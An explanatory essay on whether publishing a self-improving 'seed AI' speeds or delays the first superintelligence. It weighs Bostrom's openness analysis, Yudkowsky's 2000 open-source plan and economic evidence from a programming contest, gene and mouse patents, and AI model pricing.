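# Does publishing a seed AI's code bring a singularity sooner or later than a closed race?

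## What is being compared: a released seed AI and a closed race

A seed AI is an artificial intelligence that can improve its own design, then use the gain to improve itself again. Some researchers think such a program could improve itself from roughly human ability to superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. A project close to building one could publish the code, so that anyone could use and extend it, or keep it secret and race against rivals doing the same.

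It isn't obvious which of the two courses would bring superintelligence sooner. Publication lets more people work on the problem and spares them from repeating each other's work. But it may also weaken the incentive to fund that work, since rivals get the results for free.

The term "seed AI" comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who in 2000 drew up a plan to build one as an open-source project. Yudkowsky (1999), in the mailing-list post *Re: seed AI*, defined it as an AI that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. *Seed AI*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, adds that the rewriting happens "without human intervention". That condition matters a good deal in deciding whether seed AI already exists.

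"Singularity" has several meanings. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge uses it for the change that would follow the creation of greater-than-human intelligence. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers applies it to a runaway process in which each generation of machines builds a more intelligent one. Thorstad describes it as a fundamental discontinuity in human history. Here it means only the arrival of the first superintelligence, and its date is when any project anywhere first builds one. The arrival need not be sudden, so a superintelligence that took thirty years of slow work would still count.

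The argument that a self-improving machine would be a turning point goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good imagined a machine far better than any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

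Economists have since questioned it. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use a series of growth models to show that the explosion can fail to happen even after AI has taken over all of AI research. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, or the process may run short of something the AI cannot supply for itself, such as computing power or data. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrated the same uncertainty with a nuclear pile, where the reaction grows only if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one further neutron. Publishing a program's code changes how many people and machines work on the next improvement, but not how difficult that improvement is.

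### How close today's systems are to a seed AI

The AI systems of 2026 come fairly close to Yudkowsky's 1999 definition of a seed AI. They write software, including software for training their own successors, and they do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, treats some version of the self-improvement loop as already running, citing AI companies' reports of faster internal research.

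Current models fall short of the wiki's definition because people are still involved in improving them. The models help researchers write code and run experiments, but a better model comes from a new training run on a large computing cluster, not from a model editing its own trained network. Tadepalli simulated what would happen if the supply of chips and human researchers stopped growing, and AI progress kept accelerating by itself in 49% of the simulations. Using a different model and rough data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the present feedback loop is too weak for that, though they think it is getting stronger.

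So a system that a leading project could publish today would be an intermediate case, one that speeds up the people who are improving it. Writers on seed AI around 2000 often pictured a single program that would rewrite itself on a computer. Their arguments apply only in part to today's systems, and one reason is that "the code" no longer means one thing.

### What a project can release

Release here means making an AI project's code, trained weights or full training method permanently available to anyone. The weights are the numbers in a neural network that training adjusts, and they hold what the system has learned. The source code of a modern AI system describes the network and the training procedure, but on its own it provides only an untrained network, which can do nothing useful.

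| What the project releases | What an outsider can do with it | What the outsider still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas, in papers or talks | Write a new program that uses them | Code, data, weights, computing power |
| Source code | Run or alter the same training procedure | Data, weights, computing power |
| Trained weights | Run the finished system and adapt it | The means to train it again from the start |
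| Data | Train other systems on it | The method, the weights, computing power |
| The full training method, with code and data | Repeat every step, and change any of them | Computing power |

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024) divides 17 such components into three classes. The lowest, "Open Model", includes the network's design, the final weights and some documentation, which are enough to modify a system and build on it. "Open Tooling" adds the code for training and testing. Only "Open Science", which also includes the datasets and snapshots of the weights taken during training, lets outsiders reproduce the whole system.

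Most releases called open fall well short of that. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, prefer the term "open-weight" for models whose weights anyone can download, often without the data or the training code. They also stress that such a release cannot be undone, because people can keep copying and sharing the files indefinitely.

Full release does happen. With *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a Swiss project published models in two sizes, the weights from each stage of later training, the training code and the datasets. Partial releases are also common. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, an AI agent that does research by searching the web. Its makers published the pipeline that trained the agent, but they had started from an open-weight model whose own training data and recipe were not fully public. An outsider can repeat the agent's training but has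 to take the starting model as given.

For a seed AI, this difference could decide how much a release matters. If the system improves by using its existing weights better, or through modest further training, anyone with the weights can help improve it. If each real improvement requires training a new model from scratch, people who have only the weights can run the current generation but lack the recipe for training the next.

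### Why code spreads and computing power does not

Economists call a good non-rival when one person's use of it doesn't reduce what is left for others. Software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival. A million people can run the same program, and the millionth copy costs almost nothing. Computing power is rival. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that a chip can do only so much work at a time, so one user's calculation displaces another's, and whoever holds the chip can shut others out by unplugging it.

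Suppose ten projects have equal computing clusters, and one of them discovers a training method that gets the same result with half the computing power. If the project keeps the method secret, it has in effect doubled its own cluster. If it publishes the method, it has in effect doubled all ten, though no project has any more chips than before. The singularity hardly comes any sooner if the other nine use their new capacity to repeat what the discoverer is doing anyway, but it does come sooner if they try different things and one of those works.

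Weights are an awkward case because they are files that took computing power to produce. Anyone who downloads them skips the training run, which may have been far too expensive for them. They still have to pay to run the system, and a seed AI would need a lot of computing power to think, write code and test its ideas in experiments, probably in many copies at once. Someone with a single computer could therefore get much less research out of the same files than someone with a large data centre.

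### What counts as a closed race

In a closed race, several projects compete to build superintelligence first, and each keeps its code, weights and methods secret. Projects would also compete if a seed AI's code were published, so the two cases differ in whether rivals can use each other's work.

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016; journal version 2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, seems to have been the first academic paper directly on the subject. Bostrom took openness to mean releasing all relevant source code as promptly as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas. He treated it as a matter of degree along several dimensions. Even companies with trade secrets lose ideas when staff and interns move, and even the most open laboratory of the time could have shared more, for instance by putting webcams in its meeting rooms. A real closed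 race would therefore leak ideas, and the date of a singularity under secrecy depends partly on how fast they leak.

### Release before or after the system can improve itself

If a project publishes before its system can do much research, the release gives people a new tool or result. It can then change when a singularity arrives only if those people build on the work, avoid repeating it, or perhaps stop investing because they can no longer profit from secrets. These responses happen at the speed of human research.

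When a project publishes a working seed AI, each recipient gets a system that can do AI research and can immediately set it to improving itself, within the limits of their computing power. But the original project is running the system too, very likely on more chips than most recipients have. Release brings superintelligence sooner only if someone outside reaches it before the original project would have, or discovers something that speeds up the original project.

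Bostrom makes a related distinction between early and late openness, but for him the important moment is when AI becomes advanced enough to be dangerous if its makers cannot control it. If that moment is far off, whatever a project publishes now would probably have spread by then anyway, so present openness does little to make the final race closer. A project could in principle publish early and stop later, but Bostrom notes that if a project can withdraw its openness, that openness is not a credible promise to share the final product.

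### One project's choice or a rule for everyone

When a single project decides to publish, every other company can still keep secrets and profit from them. The field benefits from the shared work and loses little of its incentive to invest. But a law or professional norm that pushes all developers towards openness reduces what any company can expect to earn from a discovery. Some companies might spend less on research, while others might get further with the same money because they would have no patents to negotiate around and would duplicate less work.

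Bostrom judged that more openness by one developer would plausibly speed up AI, especially theoretical work and improvements to methods rather than products. He could not say whether openness imposed from outside would speed it up or slow it down. His first judgement assumes that the money a project gives up by publishing would otherwise have gone on consumption, with no effect on technology. If a company would instead have put its profits into more chips, publishing slows it down in a way his estimate leaves out.

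The estimate also reflects conditions in 2016, when Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences. Bostrom expected opening up existing research to have little effect because so much of it was already public. By 2024, according to *The Model Openness Framework*, much of the code, data and detail behind the best systems was proprietary. If a leading company published everything now, the increase in openness would be far larger than the small ones he had in mind.

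### The first arrival or the spread to many

Some claims that openness speeds up AI are about diffusion, meaning how soon most people can use a given ability. These claims are almost certainly true, because free software reaches more users than expensive or secret software does. But the date of a singularity depends on the frontier, the most capable systems in existence at a given time, and many new groups could get close to the frontier without advancing it.

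Openness can spread AI faster and still delay superintelligence. Bostrom allows for a case in which a general rule of openness slightly slows research while making everything already known cheap and widely available. Users would see AI improving quickly, even though the first superintelligence would come later. Evidence that open models spread fast or catch up with closed ones is therefore not enough to show whether superintelligence will arrive sooner or later. That would also require evidence that the work done with open models feeds back into the leading projects or overtakes them.

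### Faster and better are separate questions

I. J. Good thought that humanity's survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Many later writers have feared that one will be built before anyone knows how to control it. Both views are compatible with any answer to whether releasing a seed AI's code brings the date forward.

Bostrom treats the two questions separately and finds that the value of speed depends on whose interests count. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year, so even a modest delay could be a serious loss for people now alive if superintelligence would greatly lengthen or improve their lives. If future generations count equally, a safe transition matters much more than a few years' delay, and an earlier date leaves less time to prepare. He is cautious about whether openness is desirable overall. He welcomes openness about safety techniques and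 a project's goals, but worries that sharing code and scientific results late in the race would bring the competitors too close together for any of them to pause. The change in speed matters little to this judgement, because he does not expect marginal increases in openness to affect speed more than modestly.

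## How sharing code pools research effort

The simplest reason to expect publishing the code to bring a singularity sooner is that projects can build on each other's findings when they share code.

### An open-source plan for a seed AI

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (2000) applied this reasoning to a seed AI. He thought a mind was too complex for any single project with realistic funding to write. A closed team would spend its money writing and debugging basic tools, and each good new idea would cost it more. In an open-source project, where anyone can read the code and submit changes, a good idea would attract more programmers. One of his models was Linux, the free operating system that volunteers help write.

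Volunteers were to develop a core architecture called Aicore, and businesses were to build an industry on it, much as they had built websites on the free protocols of the World Wide Web. The early products would help programmers write and debug software. This would give companies a reason to pay for better AI, and an AI that understands source code is already partway to being able to improve its own.

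Later versions would contribute to a "Planetary AI Pool". Copies of the program on computers all over the world would try new rules of thumb and upload the ones that worked, so every other copy could use them. Yudkowsky wondered whether the pool would collect all the easy improvements in its first two days, after which nobody would have much reason to take part. He also expected it to put far more computing power into small adjustments without making the AI any smarter than the best single copy.

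The plan was open mainly to save time. Yudkowsky guessed that a couple of dozen people could probably build a seed AI given unlimited time. He didn't think they had it, because he feared that nanotechnology, which means building machines at the scale of molecules, would soon make possible a war that could destroy humanity. He therefore aimed for 2010, and preferably 2005, though he didn't call either date the most likely. He wrote that a private effort would probably be too slow for that and that "it'll take an industry". He allowed about four years to win a substantial number of users and six more for everything else.

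Even then, he expected open development to supply the tools, the components and a large pool of experienced programmers, but not to turn Aicore into a true seed AI. That step would be a very hard research project, "possibly requiring a centralized effort", and the team might then quietly rent a supercomputer to run the result.

The Singularity Institute, the nonprofit that the plan had called for, was founded in July 2000. By April 2001 Yudkowsky had added a note saying that much of the plan was obsolete. The institute no longer intended to use an open-source method. A private team would design the seed AI in three stages, and an AI industry might not be needed at all. Yudkowsky now understood seed AI better and thought it might take fewer resources than he had supposed. He had explained his new understanding in *Coding a Transhuman AI 2*, which he announced on a mailing list in May 2000,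 writing that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". The open-source plan would remain the fallback if the problem turned out to be harder than he hoped.

Nobody had built a seed AI by 2010, so the episode can't show which route would have been faster. In the note, he attributes the change to a new estimate of how much work remained, and he doesn't mention theft or misuse. Involving a whole industry makes sense if a great deal is missing, but a small team may be enough if it already has the main insight.

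### How the gain depends on the number of missing ideas

A model in a footnote by Bostrom puts this in numbers. Suppose that building an AI takes k key ideas, and that a group finds each of them independently at an average rate of R per year. The chance that the group has a given idea by time t is 1 − e^(−Rt), and the chance that it has all of them is

(1 − e^(−Rt))^k

Bostrom calls the model "too simple to be realistic". He uses it to compare a large group with a lone researcher and show why complete secrecy favours large groups. The large group is more likely to have each idea, and its advantage multiplies with every further idea the project needs.

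The same formula applies to a race. Suppose five equal labs each find any given idea at a rate of 0.2 per year, and building an AI requires five ideas, which the labs can find in any order. If they share everything immediately, they are in effect one group with R = 1. The median arrival time is then about 2.0 years, when (1 − e^(−t))^5 reaches one half.

If the labs work in secret, the race ends when one of them has all five ideas. Each lab has finished by time t with probability p = (1 − e^(−0.2t))^5, so the chance that no lab has finished is (1 − p)^5, which falls to one half after about 5.5 years.

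Rediscovery accounts for the entire difference. The secret labs find ideas just as fast as the open ones, so after 2.0 years there is an even chance that each of the five ideas exists in some lab. But the ideas are scattered across labs, and it takes about three and a half more years before any one lab is likely to have all five.

When only one idea is missing, the median wait is about 0.7 years with or without sharing, because the race ends as soon as anyone has the idea. The table gives the results for other numbers of ideas and how far total research effort would have to fall under sharing to cancel the gain.

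| Key ideas missing | Median wait if five labs work apart | Median wait if they share | Fall in total effort that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 years | 0.7 years | None |
| 2 | 2.2 years | 1.2 years | 45% |
| 5 | 5.5 years | 2.0 years | 63% |
| 10 | 8.4 years | 2.7 years | 68% |

The most important assumption is that sharing leaves total effort unchanged, but sharing may reduce investment. With five ideas missing, though, the loss would have to reach about 63% before secrecy became faster.

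The assumption that ideas can come in any order matters less. If each idea depends on the one before it, the median wait for five ideas grows to about 13.2 years without sharing and 4.7 years with sharing. Both waits are much longer, but sharing still cuts the wait by roughly the same proportion.

Sharing code shortens the wait most when research is spread over many labs of similar size. A dominant lab that shares its code with small ones gets little help in return. Suppose one lab does four-fifths of all the research and four small labs divide the rest. With five ideas missing, the big lab working alone has a median wait of about 2.6 years, and sharing shortens that only to 2.0.

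If only one of the five equal labs publishes everything it finds and the other four keep their work secret, the median wait is about 3.2 years. That one lab's openness achieves nearly two-thirds of the gain from full sharing. But the open lab can never win outright, because every rival has all of its ideas and possibly some others, so openness is an odd choice for a lab that wants to be first.

In all these cases the open labs keep sharing as they go, whereas publishing a seed AI's code once shares only the ideas found so far. The effect depends on which ideas the recipients lack. If a rival already has the one idea the publisher is missing, the release immediately gives that rival all the ideas it needs, but it doesn't help if everyone is missing the same idea.

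The figures of 5.5 and 2.0 years are best treated as an illustration, because several of the model's remaining assumptions exaggerate the benefit of sharing. Real closed labs leak, so they duplicate less work than the model assumes. Researchers take time to understand someone else's discovery, and may not recognise a key idea when they see it. Even with all the ideas, a project might need another year to build a data centre and train the system, and sharing ideas wouldn't shorten that.

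The model also assumes that five labs search five times as fast as one, which is the assumption experiments can best test. The speedup could be smaller, because labs that can see each other's work may all start trying the same thing. If five ideas are missing, sharing brings a singularity sooner as long as the five open labs together search at least 1.9 times as fast as one closed lab.

### An experiment on sharing unfinished work

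Boudreau and Lakhani (2015) tested this directly in *"Open" Disclosure of Innovations, Incentives and Follow-on Reuse*. They recruited 733 people through TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests, and gave them two weeks to write a program for a problem from Harvard Medical School. The program had to annotate a large set of genetic sequences quickly and accurately. The website scored each submission automatically, so participants could see their score and try again.

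The researchers randomly assigned people to three groups of about 245. In the closed group, participants could see each other's scores but not each other's programs. In the open group, everyone could read the full code of each submission as soon as it came in. A mixed group worked in secret for the first week and openly for the second. Each group had $1,000 a week in prize money. In the open group, half of it went to the people whose code the top scorers said they had used.

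| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who submitted a program | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Programs submitted | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Distinct approaches tried | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best score, out of 100 | 71 | 83 | 100 |

The open group had fewer participants than the closed group, and they reported working an average of 10.0 hours, against 14.1 in the closed group. Only about 60% of participants answered the question about hours. If those who answered were typical, the open group did roughly half as much total work as the closed group. It still produced the best program. In the model, when five ideas are missing, cutting total work by about half would not cancel the gain from sharing.

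The top submitters did better in the open group, where the 90th-percentile score was 94, against 47 in the closed group. The median submitter did slightly worse in the open group, scoring 11 against 13. The lower median doesn't count against openness here, because the date of a singularity depends on the best project rather than the typical one.

Sharing worked by steering people towards what was already succeeding. Of the 33 people who submitted programs in the open group, 30 read other people's code, looking at 34 programs each on average. They did most of this reading in the first week and concentrated on early and high-scoring programs. Scores in the open group then rose together, while in the closed group they went up and down with little relation to one another.

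The drawback was a narrower search. Three experts classified the programs by the combination of techniques each used, and found 19 approaches in the open group and 27 in the closed group. Some of this difference is to be expected, because the open group submitted fewer programs. But its submissions were also 52% more concentrated on a few approaches, by a standard measure.

The narrowing did no harm in this contest because people converged on good approaches. Boudreau and Lakhani don't expect this result to hold in general, and they ran each set of rules only once. They warn that sharing could lock everyone into an inferior approach when the best one is hard to recognise early on. They suggest that sharing unfinished work suits problems where people already know which approach is best and would gain little from wide experimentation.

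Much current AI research fits that description. Researchers who make a known training method more efficient, or raise a model's score on a standard test, work on code, get a measurable result and can build on each other's changes. The contest suggests that publishing code would speed up this work even if it made some people try less hard. However, contestants needed only an ordinary computer to test someone else's idea, whereas testing a new training method at full scale can take an enormous cluster.

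Sharing code helps less if superintelligence needs an approach that few researchers now favour. In Bostrom's model, the rate of discovery for that one idea would drop towards zero as everyone moved to the leading method, and finding the other four ideas sooner would not help. A closed race could then be faster, because a lab that can't see its rivals' progress is more likely to persist with an unusual approach. Whether sharing speeds up the search therefore depends partly on whether the methods of 2026 can lead all the way to superintelligence, which nobody knows yet.

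### What happened when access to genes changed

A two-week contest is too short to show how access affects research over many years. Biology offers better evidence, because access to some genes, mice or cells has changed several times while access to similar ones stayed the same.

The Human Genome Project was a public effort to read all human DNA. According to Boudreau and Lakhani, it pooled the work of more than 30 laboratories in at least 19 countries, and the laboratories agreed to publish each sequence within 24 hours. In 1998 a private company, Celera, set out to do the same job faster. It published an incomplete draft in 2001, including 1,682 genes that the public project had not yet sequenced. The public project had sequenced all of these by 2003, and until then Celera controlled their commercial use.

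Williams (2012), in *Intellectual property rights and innovation*, used this episode to measure how the restrictions affected later research. For each gene, she counted the papers linking it to a disease or other trait and checked whether anyone had developed a diagnostic test for it. By 2009 the average Celera gene had 1.2 papers, compared with 2.1 for other genes sequenced in the same year. About 3% of the Celera genes had a test, compared with 5.4% of the others.

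That comparison exaggerates the effect, because the public project had deliberately sequenced some of the most medically important genes first. So Williams also followed individual genes over time, and found that research on them increased when Celera's restrictions ended. Across her methods, she estimates that the restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20 to 30%.

Her cleanest test uses only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and the other 635 in 2003, and how much scientists had published about a gene before 2001 did not predict the year of its release. Publication rates for the two sets soon converged, but knowledge about the genes released in 2003 stayed behind for years, by an amount consistent with the permanent loss of one year's research. This suggests that researchers did not make up for the lost year by working faster afterwards,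 which bears directly on the arrival date.

Celera's restrictions were mild compared with those of a closed AI project. Anyone could look at the data, and academics could use them freely for non-commercial research. A company that hides its code and weights completely might hold back outsiders by more than 20 to 30%. But most of the people who could have done the follow-on work were outside Celera, which did not know how to develop many of the possible products. A leading AI company has a large research staff and can follow up its discoveries without help.

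There are two further reasons not to read the estimate as a delay to genetics as a whole. Researchers who avoided Celera's genes could study others, so total research probably fell by less than research on those genes did. Celera may also have sped up the sequencing itself. The public project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003 after Celera's entry, and Williams notes that many observers credit Celera with the change. She measures the effect of the restrictions with Celera already in the race, so her study can't show whether genetics would have moved faster without Celera.

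### Why sharing widened the search in mouse research

Sharing reduced the variety of approaches in the programming contest, but *Of Mice and Academics* (Murray, Aghion and colleagues, 2016) found the opposite when academics gained easier access to certain genetically engineered mice. The chemical company DuPont controlled broad patents on two important kinds. One was the Oncomouse, engineered to develop cancer. The other was made with Cre-lox, a tool that lets researchers switch off a gene in chosen tissues.

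Philippe Aghion, an economist on the team, described the restrictions in slides for the Collège de France. DuPont required even academics to accept strict licences and give it a share of the income from later discoveries. Researchers could often get an Oncomouse informally, but using it for more applied projects would break DuPont's terms. They could get Cre-lox mice only after long and costly arrangements. Other kinds of engineered mice were free to use throughout.

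The rules changed in 1998 and 1999, when DuPont signed agreements with the US National Institutes of Health that made access easier for academics, according to the American Economic Association's summary of the study. Murray and colleagues matched mice to the papers that first described them, then compared how research building on those papers changed for affected and unaffected mice. In an early version of the study, according to Williams, citations to papers on the affected mice rose by 20 to 40% relative to the rest.

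Murray and colleagues found that the increase came largely from researchers exploring a wider range of topics. The journal version of the paper also reports that new researchers entered the field, and that scientists did not create fewer new engineered mice after the change. The last result is some evidence that people keep making things when they have to share them, though licence fees were never academics' main motive.

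The difference from the contest probably comes from what people shared and what they wanted to do with it. Contestants had a single goal and could see which programs were closest to it, so they copied the leaders. When they could not see each other's code, they had to think of their own solutions. The mouse researchers each had a different question to study and needed a tool they could not easily make themselves, so denying them the mouse prevented experiments altogether.

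Both patterns could appear after the release of a seed AI. Trained weights, like an engineered mouse, take a lot of time and money to make from scratch and are useful for many kinds of research. Outsiders with unusual ideas could use them to try experiments that no leading lab would bother with. But projects racing to reach superintelligence would share a single goal, as the contestants did, and would have good reason to copy whatever was working best. Release would bring the singularity forward more if the outsiders' experiments turned up ideas that the racing projects could use.

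### Making released work easy to use

Even when research materials are already public, researchers may use them much more if they are easier to get and to trust. Furman and Stern (2010), in *Climbing Atop the Shoulders of Giants*, studied biological resource centres, which store cell lines and microorganisms, check their identity and send them to any scientist who asks. The checking matters because cells are easy to mix up. In the 1970s biologists discovered that a vigorous line called HeLa had contaminated dozens of other widely used lines, which cast doubt on decades of cancer research.

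The effect of such a centre is hard to measure because it tends to hold the most important materials. In Furman and Stern's sample, papers linked to the centre's materials had more than three times as many citations as similar papers in the same journals. To avoid this problem, Furman and Stern studied three collections that moved to the largest American centre for reasons unrelated to their scientific value. Two moved because the institutions that had kept them had funding problems, and the third moved when the scientist who ran it changed jobs.

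Furman and Stern followed 108 papers linked to these collections and 108 comparison papers. After the moves, citations to the linked papers rose by 57% to 135%, depending on the estimation method. The effect was somewhat greater for papers in less prestigious journals, where scientists may have had more doubts about the material and so gained more from an independent check. Some of the new citations could have come at the expense of other papers, so Furman and Stern chose specialised materials with few close substitutes to limit that problem.

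Scientists could already get these cells before the move, and no patents stood in the way, so the study is about convenience and reliability and can't show what happens when something secret becomes public. For AI, it suggests that how code is released matters a lot. Software doesn't get contaminated as cells can, but outsiders can waste months on code that lacks documentation, depends on a company's private tools or doesn't reproduce the reported results. A project that published its seed AI with working instructions, tests and support would probably draw much more outside research than one that only uploaded the files.

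Biologists who received a cell line usually had the laboratory to work on it. Many people who downloaded a seed AI would lack the computing power to experiment on it, so in Bostrom's model they would have a very low R however good their ideas were. The extra effort a release could draw in therefore depends more on how much of the world's research computing power belongs to people who didn't already have an equally good AI than on the number of downloads.

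## How release changes the incentive to invest in research

The five-lab example assumed that labs do as much research when they share it as when they keep it secret. A standard economic reason to doubt this is that a lab earns less from a discovery if rivals can copy it immediately, so it has less reason to pay for the next one. This is the main way openness could delay a singularity.

Bostrom traces the argument to the economists Joseph Schumpeter, in the 1940s, and Kenneth Arrow, in the 1960s. Free copying gets the most use out of existing ideas. A temporary monopoly restricts that use but gives companies a reason to look for new ones.

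Suppose a new training method costs $100 million to find and earns its discoverer $20 million a month until a rival has it. If rivals need a year to work it out, the discoverer earns $240 million and the research is well worth funding. If the discoverer publishes and rivals adopt the method within three months, it earns only $60 million, which is less than the research cost, so a company that expected to publish would not have started the project.

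If the research had cost $50 million, it would have been profitable even with the shorter monopoly. So how much publishing weakens the incentive to invest depends on how many projects are worth funding only with the longer monopoly, and on what else a developer gains by publishing.

### What a developer still earns after publishing

The three months in the example are a head start, and Bostrom points out that an inventor usually has one even when the idea is public. Rivals need time to understand a method and build it into their own systems. A developer who is first to know that a technology works can also use that knowledge to invest, for instance by buying shares in companies that will benefit. Publishing trained weights leaves a much shorter head start than publishing an idea, because a rival only has to download and run them.

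A developer can also profit from a complement, something people want more of when they have the free product. Bostrom's example is a software company that gives away a program and sells technical support for it. In AI the obvious complement is computing power. If publishing the training method led customers to spend an extra $5 million a month for a year renting the discoverer's computers, the discoverer would take in $120 million in all and the research would be profitable again.

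*The Private Value of Open Source Innovation* adds some less direct benefits. Outside programmers may improve the released product, and the company may gain more control over how the technology develops. Customers who have built on it are also less likely to switch to a competitor.

Releasing a seed AI would probably benefit the owners of computing power, because demand for chips would rise as people ran more copies of the free program. A company with large data centres might still profit after publishing, but a company that only sells access to its model would lose most of its sales. Release could shift research funding from the second kind of company to the first, and it isn't clear that the total would fall.

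Publishing also helps a lab recruit. Researchers like to present their work because it builds their reputation, and Bostrom thinks this matters most to capable young researchers, who gain the most from showing what they can do. A lab that wants to hire them therefore has a commercial reason to be open.

Companies do research partly to maintain the skill they need to understand other people's work. Economists call this skill "absorptive capacity", and it is worth more when others publish more. A company in an open field therefore has a reason to keep spending some money on research, even when it can use everyone else's results. It could probably maintain the skill with a smaller research staff than it would need to lead the field.

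Some research does not depend on monopoly profits. Universities, governments, charities and volunteers fund or do work that they expect to give away. They could continue whatever the rules on openness, but they would struggle to replace companies at the frontier of AI, where a single training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

### A model in which free inventions slow growth

Free inventions can reduce research even at companies that publish nothing. *Growth Effects of Non Proprietary Innovation* (Saint-Paul, 2002) shows how this can happen in a model of economic growth. In the model, companies pay workers to invent products, and each company has a monopoly on the products it invents and sells them above cost. A fixed number of philanthropists also invent products but give the designs away, so anyone can make these products and they sell at cost. Every new product, free or not,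 makes the next invention cheaper.

The philanthropists are extra people, so their work takes no workers away from the rest of the economy. They can still slow growth, because customers spend more of their income on the cheap non-proprietary products and less on proprietary ones. Profits from inventing then fall, companies hire fewer researchers, and the economy can lose more proprietary inventions than it gains free ones.

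Whether it does depends mainly on the markup. Let μ be the price of a proprietary product divided by the cost of making it, so that μ = 1.4 means a markup of 40%. In Saint-Paul's model, a small amount of philanthropy can raise long-run growth only if

μ + μ^(−μ/(μ−1)) > 2

The left-hand side is 1.71 at a markup of 40%, 1.97 at 70% and 2.07 at 80%. Free inventions therefore reduce long-run growth unless proprietary ones are very profitable. Saint-Paul considers markups below 70% reasonable, so he expects free inventions to reduce growth in the normal case. In his example, which uses a markup of about 43%, the number of products grows by 1% a year without philanthropists and by about 0.96% if they make up 0.1% of the workforce.

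Markups on AI models may be far higher than that. In *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026) compared prices for 43 open-weight models to which both the developer and other companies sold access. The developer typically charged about 3.7 times as much as the cheapest other seller. If the cheapest seller charges roughly what it costs to run the model, the developer's markup is around 270%, which easily meets Saint-Paul's condition. Taken literally, his model would then predict that free releases speed up AI. However, margins varied widely among developers, and Zhang and colleagues could not observe margins on closed models.

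In the model, free inventions always raise growth at first, because it takes time for enough of them to accumulate to reduce profits. This early rise may matter more than the long-run effect for the date of a singularity. If superintelligence is only a few years away, a release could bring it forward before the fall in investment has much effect.

Bostrom cites the model as a case in which even one altruistic developer can reduce total research, and refers readers to critiques of it by the economist Walter Park. The model's most serious limitation for seed AI is that it includes no gain from pooling, because it assumes a company's proprietary product makes later inventions cheaper by exactly as much as a free one does. That is fair for patents, which describe the invention in public, but outsiders can't learn much from secret code and weights. So the model isolates the downside of openness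 and leaves out its main benefit.

It also treats free inventions as finished products, but a released AI can be a tool for further research. When each invention builds on the last, even a self-interested company may gain by publishing, as long as its rivals publish too, because they are all working on the next step and the company can use what its rivals find.

Saint-Paul expects philanthropy to do more harm if the model is changed so that philanthropists sometimes produce free versions of products that companies already sell, or would otherwise have worked in industry. Both conditions apply to open-weight AI models, which compete directly with paid ones and take up scarce researchers' time.

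### How far effort could fall under a rule of openness

If a rule makes five equal labs publish while five ideas are missing, the singularity comes sooner unless their total research effort falls by more than about 63%. If only one lab publishes and the other four keep working in secret, publishing still brings the date forward unless that lab cuts its own research by about 90%.

Effort here means the rate at which labs find ideas, which usually grows more slowly than spending. The last column of the table assumes this rate grows with the square root of spending, so labs that spend four times as much find ideas twice as fast.

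| Who publishes, with five ideas missing | Fall in effort that cancels the gain | Fall in spending that cancels the gain |
|---|---|---|
| All of five equal labs | 63% | 86% |
| All labs, when one does four-fifths of the research | 20% | 36% |
| One of five equal labs | About 90% at that lab | 99% at that lab |

A rule requiring every lab to publish is more likely to slow progress than one lab's decision to publish, because the rule reduces every company's reward. When only one lab publishes, its rivals may spend a little less on research because they get some results for free, or because free products reduce their profits, as in Saint-Paul's model. But the incentive for most investment in the field stays the same.

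Even under a rule, a 63% fall in effort would be very large when the labs are equal. The 20% figure for a field with one dominant lab is more worrying, because a fairly ordinary fall in investment would be enough to delay a singularity. If only one idea is missing, any fall causes a delay.

A rule requiring publication could also give companies less reason to look for methods they would have to publish, and more reason to buy chips or collect data that the rule didn't cover. This might slow the search for ideas while making training runs larger. If existing methods only need more computing power to reach superintelligence, the shift could make it arrive sooner.

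The effect also depends on whether the rule covers future inventions or only past ones. In 1956 the American telephone company AT&T settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license the existing patents of its research arm, Bell Labs, free to almost anyone who asked. These included the transistor patents. AT&T could still charge a reasonable royalty on future patents. Bell Labs later created the Unix operating system and the image sensor used in early digital cameras.

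A similar order might discourage AI companies more than it did AT&T. AT&T kept its telephone monopoly, which paid for Bell Labs whether or not the patents earned anything. An AI company that had to publish its existing weights and methods would have no such income, and its investors might expect the government to force publication again.

### How fast closed models lose their value anyway

A developer that releases a model loses only the revenue the model would still have earned, and most models don't earn much for long. Zhang and colleagues tracked weekly sales of model versions from February 2024 to October 2026 on OpenRouter, a marketplace that resells access to models from nearly every major developer. A version that was near the frontier at launch typically lost half its share of revenue within twelve weeks of its first month on sale, and about 96% within a year. Newer models from other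 developers took about four-fifths of the lost share, while price cuts by competitors had almost no effect.

Developers usually announce that they will withdraw a version about eleven months after its release. By then the typical version has earned 88% of the revenue it will ever earn on the OpenRouter marketplace. A rule that required companies to publish weights after a year would therefore take away little of the reward for training them. But OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily, and Zhang and colleagues expect large companies with long contracts to switch more slowly.

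By their estimate, a version that cost between $100 million and $1 billion to train must reach annualized revenue of roughly $0.3 billion to $3 billion within a month of launch to repay that cost. Few developers could manage this if they released the weights immediately, because other companies could run the same weights from the first day.

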